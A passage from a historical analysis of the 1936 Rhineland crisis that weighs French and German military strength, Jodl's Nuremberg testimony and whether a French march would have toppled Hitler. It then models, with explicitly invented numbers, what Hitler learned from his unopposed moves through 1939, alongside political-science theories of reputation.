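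The claim that French resistance would have succeeded combines three predictions: that France could have forced the German troops out with few losses, that the retreat would have toppled Hitler, and that Europe would have been safer long afterwards. Each needs its own evidence, because French troop numbers, for instance, can't be used to judge the loyalty of German generals.

### The forces each side could use

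A U.S. Naval Institute article counts nearly 2.5 million men in the armies of France and its allies, against fewer than half a million on the German side. But more than half of the allied total was Soviet, and the Soviet Union had no border with Germany. Neither did Yugoslavia or Rumania. France and Czechoslovakia, whose armies could reach Germany, had about 825,000 men between them, a little under twice the article's figure of 425,800 for Germany. Tournès put the French army at home at only 340,000.

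France had a much clearer advantage in reserves. The U.S. Naval Institute gives it five million reservists to Germany's 1.85 million, and Parker thinks Germany had no trained reserves. To use this advantage, France had to call the men up, and its plans made that awkward. Jacobsen, Levine and Schwabe (1985), in *Contingency Plans for War in Western Europe, 1920-1940*, conclude that France could either mobilize its whole army fairly quickly or do nothing.

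France had intermediate steps, but they were almost entirely defensive. *Decisive Battles* (2013), a military history blog post that draws on Emmerson and the French historian Jean-Baptiste Duroselle, describes the plan in force since April 1935. The first alert sent the regulars to their posts and filled the Maginot Line. The second called up about 35,000 reservists near the border, and the third put the entire regular army on a war footing with another 120,000 reservists. These figures imply a force of about 500,000, well short of Parker's 750,000 for the *couverture*, but either force would have far outnumbered the Germans near the frontier.

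| Stage | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March | About 100,000 men stationed near the border (U.S. Naval Institute) | Three battalions west of the Rhine, at most 2,400 men, and some armed police |
| 12 March | 10 to 13 divisions at the border | Three divisions facing them, according to François-Poncet |
| After the *couverture* | About 750,000 men, according to Parker | Up to 13 divisions in support, according to Emmerson, and four weak police divisions |
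| After general mobilization | 1.2 to 3 million men (*Decisive Battles*) | An unfinished army with few or no trained reserves |

*Decisive Battles* argues that France had no force ready to manoeuvre, and estimates that assembling one would have taken two weeks or more and produced only 30,000 to 40,000 men with 40 to 60 tanks. But *Decisive Battles* found no order of battle for 1936 and worked backwards from the French army of 1939, and the French did move ten or more divisions to the border in under a week. Those divisions were there to man fortifications and may have lacked the transport to advance far. Entering the Saarland, an option Gamelin was prepared to consider, would have required little transport because Saarbrücken lies on the frontier, and only one German battalion was in the city.

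The French would also have had more guns. The German force had 156, or twelve for each of its 13 artillery battalions. A French infantry division had 48 field guns and howitzers by 1940, so if the divisions of 1936 were similar, four of them would have outgunned the German force. There is therefore good evidence that France could have taken the border towns within days of deciding to.

Reaching the Rhine would have been much harder. The French army had trained for the "methodical battle", in which infantry advanced about five kilometres behind heavy shellfire and then stopped while the artillery moved up. Saarbrücken is some 125 kilometres from the Rhine at Mainz, so at one such advance a day the march would have taken more than three weeks, long enough for Germany to bring up troops by rail. The route from Aachen to Cologne was about half as long, but the French needed Belgian permission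 to use it. They might have moved faster against a few battalions, but not with their tanks in the lead, because in 1934 all but three of their 40 tank battalions still had a model from the First World War.

According to Emmerson, the German army assigned four corps with 13 divisions to support the Rhineland force, including all three of its new armoured divisions. These divisions were far from ready, as the army had fewer than 13,000 officers for about 480,000 men in 1935. But they would have been defending a river line on their own soil, and Hitler seems to have counted on holding it. *Decisive Battles* quotes a version of his 1938 remark to Schuschnigg in which he said that the Germans would have had to withdraw perhaps 60 kilometres (roughly the distance from Aachen to the Rhine) but would then have held the French.

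*Decisive Battles* imagines a campaign in which the French cross the border on 22 March, take eight days to get past the villages north of Saarbrücken, and are still fighting around Trier and Kaiserslautern when the League imposes an armistice in mid-April. It considers such a stalemate at least as likely as a German defeat. The scenario is guesswork and may favor the Germans too much, since the French advance with a small force while the rest of their army is still mobilizing. With the support of the full *couverture*, they would probably have cleared the west bank eventually.

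France could also have acted by sea or air instead of on land. Flandin raised the possibility of blockading Bremen and Hamburg, seizing German ships, and landing marines on Heligoland, a small German island in the North Sea. The navy called these operations risky and unproductive. The air force feared that bombing Germany would bring retaliation against Paris. Neither naval action nor bombing would have directly forced German troops out of the Rhineland, though a blockade might have hurt Germany, which was already short of foreign currency.

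Shirer's phrase "without the risk of a serious war" is too strong. German orders required the troops to fight as they fell back, and even a complete French success west of the Rhine would have left German garrisons in the strip east of the river. To restore the whole zone, France would have had to cross the Rhine against the main German army or persuade Hitler to give way first.

### Jodl's testimony

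The best-known military evidence for an easy French victory comes from Alfred Jodl, who headed the war ministry's home defence section in 1936 and later ran operations for the German high command. He testified at the Nuremberg trials that, in Germany's situation, "the French covering army could have blown us to pieces". Jodl was in a position to know, and his superiors' reactions in March 1936 support his testimony. Fritsch was astonished by the number of French divisions, and Blomberg wanted to withdraw the western battalions.

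But Jodl was on trial for planning aggressive war, and he would look less guilty if he had thought his army too weak to fight. His counsel, Franz Exner, made this argument in July 1946. According to the newspaper report *No Guilt Felt*, which misdates the march to 1935, Exner said that the generals had felt like gamblers when they carried it out and that none of them had considered an offensive before the war. He also claimed that in 1938 Germany could not have fielded even a sixth as many divisions as France, Poland and Czechoslovakia combined.

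According to the newspaper report *War Crimes Tribunal*, Jodl had already testified in June 1946 that the German troops in the Siegfried Line in 1939 were too few to man all its emplacements. Germany had built these fortifications in the west by then.

Jodl's testimony can be self-serving and still true, and the German army was weak in 1936. But how believable his remark is depends on which French and German forces he meant. If by "covering army" he meant the force that the *couverture* would have produced, he was describing what France could have done after a partial mobilization that its cabinet never ordered. The remark is very believable if he meant the few German battalions west of the Rhine, but much less so if he also meant the 13 divisions behind them.

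His evidence also counts against Shirer's claim that this was the last chance. If Germany could not man its western forts in 1939, France had another chance that year, while most of the German army was in Poland. But by then the French would have had to attack fortifications in a war that had already begun. His testimony therefore supports the view that 1936 was an easier chance more than the view that it was the last.

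### Would a retreat have brought Hitler down?

Shirer was certain that Hitler "could never have survived such a fiasco", and he quoted Hitler as saying that a retreat "would have spelled collapse". Several German officers agreed after the war. Heinz Guderian, the tank general, told French officers that if France had intervened in 1936, Germany would have been sunk and Hitler would have fallen. Peter Sichel, a wartime American intelligence officer who later ran the CIA's base in Berlin, told Grossman that members of the German general staff had said under interrogation they would have moved to overthrow Hitler themselves.

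These claims are weaker than Jodl's because the officers were describing what they would have done in a situation that never arose, while Jodl was describing the size of an army, which other records can confirm. Sichel was also recalling, decades later, what prisoners had told their interrogators. The prisoners had a strong motive to say it, because it presented them as secret opponents of Hitler and made the French partly responsible for his survival.

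The American historian Ernest May found no evidence that the generals seriously opposed Hitler in 1936, and Emmerson found no organized resistance in the army. According to *Decisive Battles*, Emmerson thought Hitler and his generals were well satisfied with each other for about a year after March 1936 and fell out only in 1937 or 1938. Some of this satisfaction came from the success itself, so it is a poor guide to how the generals would have felt after a humiliation. But Sichel's officers claimed they had been ready to act, and such readiness should have left some trace from before the march.

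A defeat might have led quickly to a coup, since coups do not always need a long conspiracy. Some officers started plotting in 1938, when they feared a war over Czechoslovakia. In 1936, however, the generals mostly shared Hitler's aim and disagreed with him about the timing. After a forced retreat, they might have demanded more control over risky foreign policy decisions, or the dismissal of whoever had encouraged the move into the Rhineland, without wanting a new government.

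A French attack might have rallied the generals to Hitler. Emmerson points out that Hitler could have remilitarized the zone without moving any soldiers, by declaring the armed police there part of the army. He suspects that Hitler preferred to send troops partly because a French attack on them would concern the whole nation, "including, especially, the generals". Emmerson admits that this is speculation, but an attack could plausibly have had that effect whatever Hitler intended. Officers who thought the march reckless would still have found it hard to overthrow the government while France was attacking Germany.

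Voters could not have removed Hitler either. He held a plebiscite on the remilitarization on 29 March, but it offered them only one list of candidates. He had also survived an embarrassment in July 1934, when he disowned an attempted Nazi coup in Austria after Mussolini moved troops to the border. A retreat from the Rhineland would have been worse, because he had publicly sworn not to retreat and the troops were his own.

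A humiliation would probably have weakened Hitler, but there is little evidence that it would have toppled him. Suppose, for illustration, that France had a 75 per cent chance of forcing a retreat and that a retreat had a 20 per cent chance of ending his rule. French resistance would then have had a 15 per cent chance of removing him. That could still justify a great deal of risk, given that the war killed tens of millions of people, but it is far from Shirer's certainty.

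### Silverstone's argument and the Ruhr

Silverstone thinks a French victory might have had bad results if Hitler had stayed in power. His book *From Hitler's Germany to Saddam's Iraq*, reviewed in The American Conservative's *The Temptation for Preventative War Just Won't Go Away*, treats a French march as a preventive war, an attack on a growing rival before it becomes dangerous. He argues that winning such a war would not have removed the German threat and would have given Germans a new reason for revenge. British leaders feared this in 1936, and he considers their refusal to fight sensible.

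Silverstone also cites the Iraqi nuclear reactor that Israel bombed in 1981. Before the raid, Iraq's weapons programme was disorganized and had no budget. Afterwards Saddam Hussein put serious resources into it, and by 1987 his scientists expected to have a bomb by the mid-1990s. The comparison with Germany is weak on this point, because a French attack could hardly have started an arms programme that was already running at full speed.

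France had used force against Germany before. In January 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr to collect unpaid reparations. The German army was too small to resist, so the government called on the population to refuse all cooperation and printed money to support the strikers, which made an already severe inflation catastrophic. The government gave up in September. France had won, but it could not turn the victory into lasting control, and its troops left in 1925.

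Much of what followed supports Silverstone. According to *Decisive Battles*, the occupation angered Germans, gave the far right excellent propaganda, turned European opinion in Germany's favour, and helped to defeat the French prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, in the election of 1924. Watt describes the Rhineland as a source of permanent irritation between France and Britain, and thinks the evacuation removed the irritant "but not its ability to irritate". British distrust of France in 1936 was thus partly a result of France's previous march into Germany.

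The occupation of the Ruhr in 1923 did not lead directly to a more aggressive Germany. Gustav Stresemann, the chancellor who ended German passive resistance, stayed on as foreign minister in the governments that accepted a new reparations plan in 1924 and the demilitarized zone at Locarno in 1925. Hitler's attempt to seize power in Munich in November 1923, at the height of the crisis, failed within a day, and his party won less than 3 per cent of the vote in the election of 1928. American loans and the French withdrawal did much to calm Germany, so little of this can be credited to the occupation. Still, German resentment of the occupation was evidently not enough to bring the Nazis to power before the Depression.

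How far the precedent of the Ruhr occupation applies depends on what France would have done after marching in. A short operation that ended when the German soldiers left would have given local people less to resent than the two and a half years that foreign troops spent in the Ruhr. Gamelin's idea of seizing the Saarland as a bargaining counter was closer to the Ruhr occupation, and might have been resented even more, because Saarlanders had voted by about nine to one in January 1935 to rejoin Germany.

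The German government had also changed since 1923, when France had to worry about turning a moderate government, or its voters, into enemies. *Appeasement Reconsidered* (Record, 2005) argues that Hitler could be neither satisfied nor deterred, and that war was coming as long as he remained in power. If so, a French victory could not have made his intentions much worse, and Silverstone's fear of creating a vengeful Germany is less relevant to 1936 than to 1923, although a French victory might have made more Germans willing to follow Hitler.

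### What a delay was worth

The best reply to Silverstone is that a French victory could have been valuable even if it had not settled the conflict with Germany. If war was coming anyway, France had good reason to want it later and on better terms. Gamelin gave the reason on 19 February 1936, when, according to *Decisive Battles*, he said that France needed the demilitarized zone until the unusually small age groups born during the First World War had passed through the army, which would take until at least 1940 to 1942.

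If the Rhineland had stayed demilitarized, Germany could have attacked Czechoslovakia or Poland only by leaving the Ruhr exposed or keeping many more divisions in the west. France's allies would also have seen France fight. The U.S. Naval Institute lists Belgium's declaration of neutrality in October 1936 among Germany's gains from the march. Belgium was already moving away from France for domestic reasons, so a French success might not have stopped it, but French inaction gave it no reason to reconsider.

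A public humiliation could have weakened Hitler inside Germany even without a coup. *Decisive Battles* suggests that his success in the Rhineland increased the generals' respect for his judgement. A forced retreat would have proved Beck and the other cautious officers right, and Hitler would have found it harder to overrule them the next time.

However, the delay might have been short. Hitler had first planned the march for 1937, and the German army was growing faster than the French. Unless France kept troops in the Rhineland, it would have had to be ready to march again within a year or two, against a stronger opponent and perhaps at a worse moment. Britain would have been better armed by then, but it might have been less willing to use its forces to help France.

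This last risk was serious. RealClearHistory's *Reflecting on the Rhineland Crisis* (2026) points out that later historians might have condemned France and Britain for overreacting if they had used force against a non-violent move within German territory. It places the real turning point in March 1939, when German troops occupied Prague and nobody could still believe that Hitler only wanted to unite Germans. If a French march had succeeded in 1936, people would not have seen what it had prevented. Many in Britain might have gone on thinking of Hitler as a wronged man with limited aims and blamed France for the next crisis.

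The case for a French march is fairly strong if its purpose was to gain time. France could very probably have taken the border districts and, with a partial mobilization, forced the Germans back to the Rhine, though it would have had to fight. It is much less certain whether France would have regained the whole zone, and for how long. The idea that Hitler would have fallen from power rests mainly on what he and his officers said afterwards. Only his fall could have made the later war as easy to prevent as Churchill claimed.

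## What Hitler learned: his moves from Austria in 1934 to Poland in 1939

France may have lost more than the zone itself by staying out of the Rhineland. A common view is that Hitler concluded from the French inaction that Britain and France would not fight, and took larger and larger risks until he misjudged them over Poland in 1939. This is plausible but hard to test, because the march also made Germany stronger. Hitler may have taken the later risks because he had become more confident that he would not be opposed, or just because he had more power.

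### Eight moves in five years

| Move | Risk taken | Opposition met | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, July 1934 | War with Italy over a coup by Austrian Nazis | Italian divisions at the Brenner pass | Hitler disowned the coup and courted Italy |
| Conscription, March 1935 | Sanctions or an attack while the army was small | Joint condemnation by Britain, France and Italy | A naval agreement with Britain, then the Rhineland |
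| Rhineland, March 1936 | A French attack on a small force | Protests, a League finding, French divisions at the border | Two years of fortifying and rearming |
| Austria, March 1938 | Intervention by Italy or France | Protests, while Italy consented | Pressure on Czechoslovakia |
| May crisis, 1938 | Little, since no German attack was imminent | Czech partial mobilization, British and French warnings | An order to be ready to attack by 1 October |
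| Munich, September 1938 | War with Czechoslovakia, France and Britain | Czech, French and British military preparations, then concessions | The occupation of Prague |
| Prague, March 1939 | Little at once, more later | Protests, then a British guarantee to Poland | Demands on Poland |
| Poland, September 1939 | War with Britain and France | Polish resistance and two declarations of war | A general war |

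On 25 July 1934 Austrian Nazis murdered the chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, and tried to seize power. Historians disagree about how directly Hitler ordered the coup. Dollfuss was a protégé of Mussolini, who massed several divisions at the Brenner, the main pass between Italy and Austria, and threatened war. Hitler disowned the plotters, and the Austrian government crushed them. Hitler still wanted Austria, but he had learned that he needed Italy's consent to take it.

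When Germany brought back conscription in March 1935, other countries protested but did not act. Britain, France and Italy met at Stresa in April and, according to RealClearHistory, agreed to respond resolutely to any further German breach, such as sending troops into the Rhineland. Two months later Britain signed a treaty that let Germany build a navy 35 per cent the size of the British one, although Versailles forbade this. Well before March 1936, therefore, Hitler had good evidence that his opponents were divided.

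Hitler himself began the story even earlier, with Germany's departure from the League of Nations in 1933. He did so in a speech to his commanders on 23 November 1939, which a prosecutor read out at Nuremberg and the website PHDN (1945) reproduces. Many "prophets", he said, had predicted that leaving the League would lead to a foreign occupation of the Rhineland. He described rearmament, conscription and the march of 1936 in much the same way, saying that each time others had foretold disaster and few had believed in him. If he was learning from success, the Rhineland was one of several lessons.

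Hitler annexed Austria in March 1938 almost without preparation. Chancellor Schuschnigg had called a vote on Austrian independence at four days' notice, and Hitler sent in his army the day before it was due. As he had before the Rhineland, he assured his nervous generals that Britain and France would not use force, and he was right again. He had reasons for confidence besides the memory of 1936. Mussolini had sent word the evening before the invasion that he would not object, and France had no government because its prime minister had resigned two days before the invasion.

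Two months later Hitler met what looked like firm resistance. On 20 May 1938 the Czech government, alarmed by reports of German troop movements, called up some reservists, and Britain and France warned Berlin against an attack. Germany had not been about to attack, but when no attack came, Western newspapers reported that Hitler had backed down. A draft military directive dated 20 May stated that he did not intend to smash Czechoslovakia in the immediate future without provocation. The version he signed on 30 May stated his "unalterable decision" to do so in the near future and required the army to be ready by 1 October.

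The crisis clearly hardened Hitler, but it is weak evidence that resistance in general provoked him. He had been talking about attacking the Czechs since the previous November, so the crisis changed only the date and the condition that he should have a pretext. In 1934 Mussolini's divisions had stopped a move on Austria that was already under way, and Hitler could blame it on the Austrian Nazis. In May 1938 there was no German move to stop, yet the foreign press humiliated him by reporting that he had backed down.

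That September he came close to the war he had ordered. Czechoslovakia mobilized more than a million men, France recalled several hundred thousand reservists, and Britain mobilized its fleet. On the 28th, with Mussolini urging him to negotiate, Hitler agreed to a conference at Munich. Britain and France gave him the Sudetenland there, the Czech border region where most inhabitants were German. He got nearly everything he had publicly demanded, but he put off his war. Two and a half years after the Rhineland, he could still hesitate when the other side prepared to fight.

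In November 1939 Hitler told his commanders it had been clear to him "from the first moment" that the Sudetenland would not satisfy him. On 15 March 1939 his troops occupied Prague and what was left of the Czech lands. Britain protested and, on 31 March, promised to support Poland if it resisted an attack. Hitler planned to invade Poland on 26 August, but postponed the invasion on the 25th, when Britain signed an alliance with Poland and Mussolini told him that Italy was not ready for war. He invaded on 1 September.

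### Signs of a new certainty

The best-known account of how success changed Hitler comes from his British biographer, Kershaw (2013), in *Hitler 1936–1945*, the German edition of a book first published in 2000. Kershaw writes that by 1936 Hitler thought himself infallible, and that the march had plainly shown the weakness of France and Britain. Official results gave Hitler the support of 98.9 per cent of voters in the plebiscite on 29 March. Kershaw distrusts that figure but is sure that nearly all Germans applauded. Reviews in History's *Hitler 1889-1936* notes that the first volume of the biography ends at this point, with Hitler convinced that Providence had ordained his actions.

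The usual evidence for this is the "sleepwalker" speech in Munich on 14 March 1936, in which Hitler also said that neither threats nor warnings would turn him from the path Providence had set for him. Eight days later he said that the world had come to "the turning point of an age", a line that *Hitler and the Rhineland, 1936*, by the former British diplomat Henderson, quotes.

These were campaign speeches, made to win votes for the plebiscite and to impress the powers negotiating in London. Hitler had also invoked Providence on 7 March, before he knew that the march would succeed. In a passage Kershaw quotes, he told the Reichstag that Providence had granted him great successes over the past three years. So the language of destiny does not by itself show a change of mind. Kershaw bases his judgement on more than two speeches, but the growing conceit he describes began before the Rhineland,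 which strengthened it.

A change in how Hitler treated his generals would be better evidence, since he had less reason to perform for them. On 5 November 1937 he argued at length to the heads of the armed forces and Foreign Minister Neurath that Germany needed more land in Europe and could get it only by force. His adjutant wrote up the meeting five days later (Hossbach, 1937, *Summary of Hitler’s Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services*). Hitler wanted to act by 1943–45 at the latest, before other countries caught up in armaments, and earlier if civil strife or a war with Italy tied France down. He believed that Britain almost certainly, and France probably, had "tacitly written off the Czechs".

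Blomberg and Fritsch objected repeatedly, insisting that Germany must not have Britain and France as enemies. Fritsch reckoned that even if a war with Italy occupied about twenty French divisions in the Alps, France would still be much stronger than Germany in the west and able to invade the Rhineland. Blomberg added that the German fortifications there had insignificant value and that the four motorized divisions meant for the west could hardly move. Twenty months after the French had failed to march, the two most senior German soldiers still thought the French might do so. Hitler repeated that he was convinced Britain would stay out and that France would not fight without it.

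Hossbach's record needs to be read with care, because Hitler may have exaggerated both his certainty and his timetable to get the service chiefs to cooperate. The chiefs were competing for resources, and Wright and Stafford point out in *A Blueprint for World War?* that the chiefs had wanted the meeting because a steel shortage was holding up rearmament.

Within three months Blomberg and Fritsch had lost their posts, and Hitler had taken supreme command himself, according to The History Place's *World War II in Europe*. Neurath went at the same time. The two generals fell over scandals, about Blomberg's marriage and a false accusation against Fritsch, and not directly because of the quarrel in November. But Hitler was able to remove them partly because their warnings had been wrong before. Beck, who opposed war over Czechoslovakia, resigned as chief of the general staff in August 1938 after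 failing to persuade the other generals to join him in resisting it.

Remilitarizing the Rhineland probably did more to weaken the people who might have restrained Hitler than to change his opinion of the French. He had not expected France to march. His generals had, and each prediction of disaster that failed to come true made the next one easier to ignore. In November 1939, when an attack in the west faced most of the same objections, he recited his successes to his commanders as an argument for obedience.

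Hitler made his most famous remark about his opponents on 22 August 1939, when he told his commanders of the coming attack on Poland. In the version on Fordham University's website, he called the French and British prime ministers, Daladier and Chamberlain, "poor worms" whom he had got to know at Munich and who would be too cowardly to attack. Consider the Source New York's *Translation of Hitler's Obersalzberg Speech* (1947) explains that the Nuremberg tribunal received this version through an American journalist, thought it unreliable and did not use it. The German historian Norman Domeier has since defended records of the speech as genuine, according to Notes from Poland (2022).

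The dispute matters little here, because another set of notes, which the tribunal did accept, contains a similar sentence about little worms seen at Munich. Hitler's contempt is therefore well attested, but he traced it to Munich, where he had met Chamberlain and Daladier, and not to the Rhineland. Neither man had been prime minister in March 1936.

### Old aims, new estimates

Some historians doubt that Hitler learned anything important from his opponents, because they think he knew what he wanted all along. In *The Mistakes*, a review of Zara Steiner's history of the 1930s, the British historian Evans writes that Hitler had fixed his intentions long before he came to power. The judges at Nuremberg took a similar view. In their judgment, reproduced by PHDN, they quoted his November 1939 remark that "the decision to strike was always in me" and concluded that he had attacked Austria, Czechoslovakia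 and Poland according to plan.

Hitler encouraged this reading in *Hitler's Secret Speech to Military Commanders* (1939), claiming that everything he had done since 1933 had followed an existing plan. By his account, Germany first left the League, then rearmed, then openly declared that it was rearming. He said that any further step required remilitarizing the Rhineland, and that after that he would have to deal with Austria and the Czechs.

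Hitler was speaking in February 1939, after a run of successes, to officers who had doubted him, so he had good reason to present luck as foresight. Even so, he admitted that he had not known beforehand when to leave the League of Nations, how fast he could rearm, or whether to take Austria or Czechoslovakia first, and that he had moved the remilitarization of the Rhineland forward by a year. He explained that he would carry out each step when he thought the circumstances were right.

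Hitler could have fixed aims and still learn from events, since he had to estimate each time what he could get away with. French inaction in 1936 could have made him think the next step was safer and so take it sooner, though it can't have given him the wish to expand eastward. But France had not yet failed to respond when he decided to run the risk in the Rhineland a year early, so some of his boldness must have come from elsewhere.

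### How much should one success teach?

The French had to decide whether marching was worth the risk that the Germans would resist, while Hitler had to decide whether each move was worth the risk that other countries would resist him. Suppose a move brings him a gain *G* if nobody resists and a loss *L* if somebody does, and that he thinks resistance has probability *p*. On average he wins (1 − *p*)*G* and loses *pL*, so he should gamble if *p* is below *G* / (*G* + *L*). If the loss would be twice the gain, he should gamble only when the chance of resistance is below one in three.

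How far an unopposed march should lower *p* depends on what kinds of opponent Hitler thinks he may be facing. Suppose he considers three kinds equally likely: one who is firm about everything, one who is firm only about vital interests, and one who never fights. Their chances of resisting in the Rhineland are 0.9, 0.1 and 0 respectively. When nobody resists, he updates his belief in each kind by multiplying it by the chance that such an opponent would have stayed at home, then dividing by the sum of the three products, which is two-thirds.

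| Kind of opponent | Belief before | Chance of staying at home | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm about everything | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.05 |
| Firm only about vital interests | 0.333 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.45 |
| Never firm | 0.333 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.50 |

Hitler learned from the Rhineland that his opponents were very unlikely to be the kind who would fight over everything. He learned little about whether they would fight for a vital interest, because opponents willing to do that would probably have let the Rhineland go too.

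Suppose that both kinds of firm opponent had a 0.9 chance of fighting for Poland. Before the march, the risk of war over Poland was 0.9 × 0.667, or 60 per cent. After it, the risk is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent. If the loss from such a war would be twice the gain from an unopposed attack, Hitler should still not attack, because 45 per cent is well above the break-even risk of one in three.

He would reach a very different answer if he ignored the possibility of an opponent who fights only for vital interests. If he started with even odds that the opponent was always firm or never firm, the same French inaction would reduce the chance of a firm opponent to 9 per cent. The risk of war over Poland would then appear to be about 8 per cent, and attacking would look like an excellent bet. Someone who attributes the inaction to cowardice makes roughly this mistake, because he expects a coward to give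 way over everything.

Munich should have taught Hitler more than the Rhineland did, because the Sudetenland mattered more to France. France had a treaty with Czechoslovakia and lost a well-fortified ally. If an opponent who is firm only about vital interests had a 50 per cent chance of fighting for the Sudetenland, and one who is always firm had a 90 per cent chance, then the risk of war over Poland falls after Munich from 45 to about 28 per cent, below one in three. On these assumptions, Hitler's remark about the men he saw at Munich makes more sense than a similar remark about the Rhineland would have.

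The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the opponent stays the same from one crisis to the next. But Britain and France both changed prime ministers and spent heavily on arms between 1936 and 1939, so a government that had no usable army in one crisis might have had one by the next.

### What Germany gained in the Rhineland

Hitler could also have grown bolder because his position had improved. On 18 May 1936 Neurath told William Bullitt, an American diplomat, that Germany would do nothing active abroad until "the Rhineland had been digested". It would restrain the Austrian Nazis and keep quiet about Czechoslovakia, he said, until it had built fortifications on the French and Belgian borders. He expected the countries of central Europe to change their foreign policies once they saw that France could no longer enter Germany at will.

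Events mostly followed this forecast. Hitler seized no territory for two years after the march. In July 1936 he signed an agreement recognizing Austrian independence. He sent aircraft and later troops to help General Franco in the Spanish civil war, but did not risk a direct clash with France. The delay makes sense if he was waiting for fortifications and trained conscripts, but it would be odd if the main effect of March 1936 had been to convince him that France would never fight.

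The fortifications were slow to become useful. Blomberg still dismissed them in November 1937, though at the same meeting Hitler was already counting on them to stop a French attack. Much of the work on the Siegfried Line began only after the May crisis of 1938, when Hitler ordered construction to be greatly accelerated. That summer the general commanding in the west warned him that the available troops could not hold the line for long. Even so, Hitler told his commanders in November 1939 that he had needed to finish the western fortifications before he could move on from Austria.

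Belgium's declaration of neutrality in October 1936, only partly a result of the march into the Rhineland, made the German defences easier to hold. French troops could no longer expect to cross Belgium to reach the Ruhr, as Gamelin had hoped to do in March, so a French land attack would have to come mainly through the roughly 150 kilometres between the Moselle and the Rhine. In November 1937 Hitler told his commanders not to expect the French to advance through Belgium or the Netherlands without British support.

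German rearmament would have continued without the Rhineland, but the region helped. The army gained recruits and garrisons there, and the region's industry was no longer exposed to a French advance. In 1939 Germany mobilized just over a hundred divisions, up from the 36 it had announced in 1935. Later conquests also contributed. Hitler predicted in 1937 that taking Austria and Czechoslovakia would provide men for about twelve more divisions and shorten Germany's frontiers, which would free troops for use elsewhere.

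France's eastern allies drew the conclusions Neurath wanted. In June 1936 the chiefs of staff of Czechoslovakia, Rumania and Yugoslavia met and agreed that they could expect little effective French help in a war with Germany. The Czech president, Edvard Beneš, considered giving up the French alliance for an understanding with Hitler, until he realized that his country would lose its independence.

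The challenger's rule helps separate these gains from any lesson Hitler learned. Learning that opponents are weak lowers *p*, the chance of resistance, while fortifications lower *L*, the loss if someone does resist. Hitler also feared delay, telling the 1937 meeting that Germany's relative strength would decline after 1943–45. If *W* is his loss from waiting, he should gamble when *p* is below (*G* + *W*) / (*G* + *L*).

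| Illustrative case | Risk of war over Poland | Gamble if the risk is below | Gamble? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Rhineland, *L* twice *G* | 60% | 33% | No |
| Lesson of the Rhineland only | 45% | 33% | No |
| Fortifications only, *L* equal to *G* | 60% | 50% | No |
| Lesson and fortifications | 45% | 50% | Yes |
| Lesson, and waiting costs half of *G* | 45% | 50% | Yes |
| Lessons of the Rhineland and Munich | 28% | 33% | Yes |

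In this example, the lesson of the Rhineland and the fortifications are together enough to justify an attack on Poland, but neither would be enough alone. Several combinations give the same result, so historians cannot judge how much Hitler had learned from his later boldness alone and must also look at the reasons he gave.

### The dispute over reputation

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether a state that gives way once invites further challenges. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), the American scholar Daryl Press argues that leaders in a crisis judge an opponent's threats by its present power and the interests at stake, and hardly at all by whether it kept its word in the past. His cases include the German decisions of 1938 and 1939. If he is right, giving up the Rhineland would have harmed the credibility of France's later threats only by making France weaker.

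Much of what Hitler said supports Press. The reasons he gave Hassell in February 1936 for expecting France not to march all concerned the situation at the time. In November 1937 he expected Britain to stay out because of troubles in its empire and the prospect of another long war. He expected France to stay out because it would lack British help and face German fortifications. Hossbach's record of the meeting does not mention France's inaction in 1936, although it would have been an obvious reply to generals who feared a French invasion of the Rhineland. But Hitler introduced his talk as based on his experience in power, so the memory of 1936 may have influenced him without his mentioning it.

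One remark in the same record runs against the usual idea of reputation, which is that a government that gives way once is expected to do so again. Italy had conquered Abyssinia in 1936 despite British opposition, and Hitler thought that after such a loss of prestige Britain would not return East Africa, the colony it had taken from Germany in the First World War. On this reasoning, a government that has recently given way may become more stubborn because it can't risk another loss of prestige.

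Jonathan Mercer, another American political scientist, had reached a conclusion close to Press's with a different argument in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996). He relies on a finding from psychology that people tend to explain behaviour they dislike by a person's character and behaviour they like by the circumstances. Observers welcome an opponent's retreat, so they attribute it to the situation and do not expect it to happen again, but they dislike an ally's retreat and conclude that the ally is weak. A state can therefore easily get a reputation for weakness among its friends but seldom among its enemies.

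The reaction of France's allies fits Mercer's theory well. French inaction dismayed the staffs in Prague, Bucharest and Belgrade, and they expected more of it. Hitler's reaction fits much less well. He welcomed what Daladier and Chamberlain did at Munich, so according to Mercer he should have explained it by their lack of aircraft or the mood of their voters. Instead he called them worms and predicted that they would behave the same way over Poland. This remark is also the strongest evidence against Press, although it is a single line in a long speech. Even the disputed version of the speech goes on to mention German self-sufficiency and Russian raw materials, which would help Germany survive a blockade.

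In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue that reputation matters, and that studying leaders in the middle of a crisis misses most of its effect because a state with a good reputation faces fewer crises to begin with. In their statistics on international disputes, a state's past behavior was closely linked to whether others challenged it later. They also object to treating reputation and interests as competing explanations, since observers judge a state's interests partly by what it did before.

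When Hitler said that Britain and France had written off the Czechs, he was making a claim about their interests, as Press would expect. But he could not have inferred those interests from geography alone. France had a treaty with Czechoslovakia and an obvious reason to want a strong ally on Germany's far side, yet in 1936 it had let Germany close the route by which a French army could help that ally. If France had fought for the route, Hitler would have found it much harder to describe the French as indifferent to the Czechs. The lesson of 1936 could therefore have influenced him even if he did not give it as a reason.

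That argument is reasonable but hard to refute, since it can explain away Hitler's silence about the Rhineland. There is less direct evidence that he learned from March 1936 than the popular story suggests. His statements show the influence of Munich and of the material gains more clearly.

Henderson, the British ambassador in Washington during the Falklands war of 1982, lists later leaders who had the Rhineland in mind. They include Eden when Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal in 1956, Margaret Thatcher when Argentina occupied the Falklands, and George Bush when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Leaders who believe that reputation matters may fight to protect it, so the belief can lead to war whether or not it is correct about Hitler.

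### What Hitler's opponents were learning

Hitler and his opponents were trying to judge each other. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models the opponents' side of this problem, with Munich as its main example. In the model, only the attacker knows how much it would gain from each of two victims. When it attacks one, the other has to guess whether it will be next. If both knew they were targets, they would fight together, because that is better for them than surrendering. So the attacker can take them one at a time only if the second victim thinks the attacker may want only the first.

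The second victim stays out if it thinks its chance of being next is lower than the expected harm from fighting together divided by the harm from being conquered. If fighting together would do it half as much harm as conquest, for instance, it joins only when it thinks that chance is above 50 per cent.

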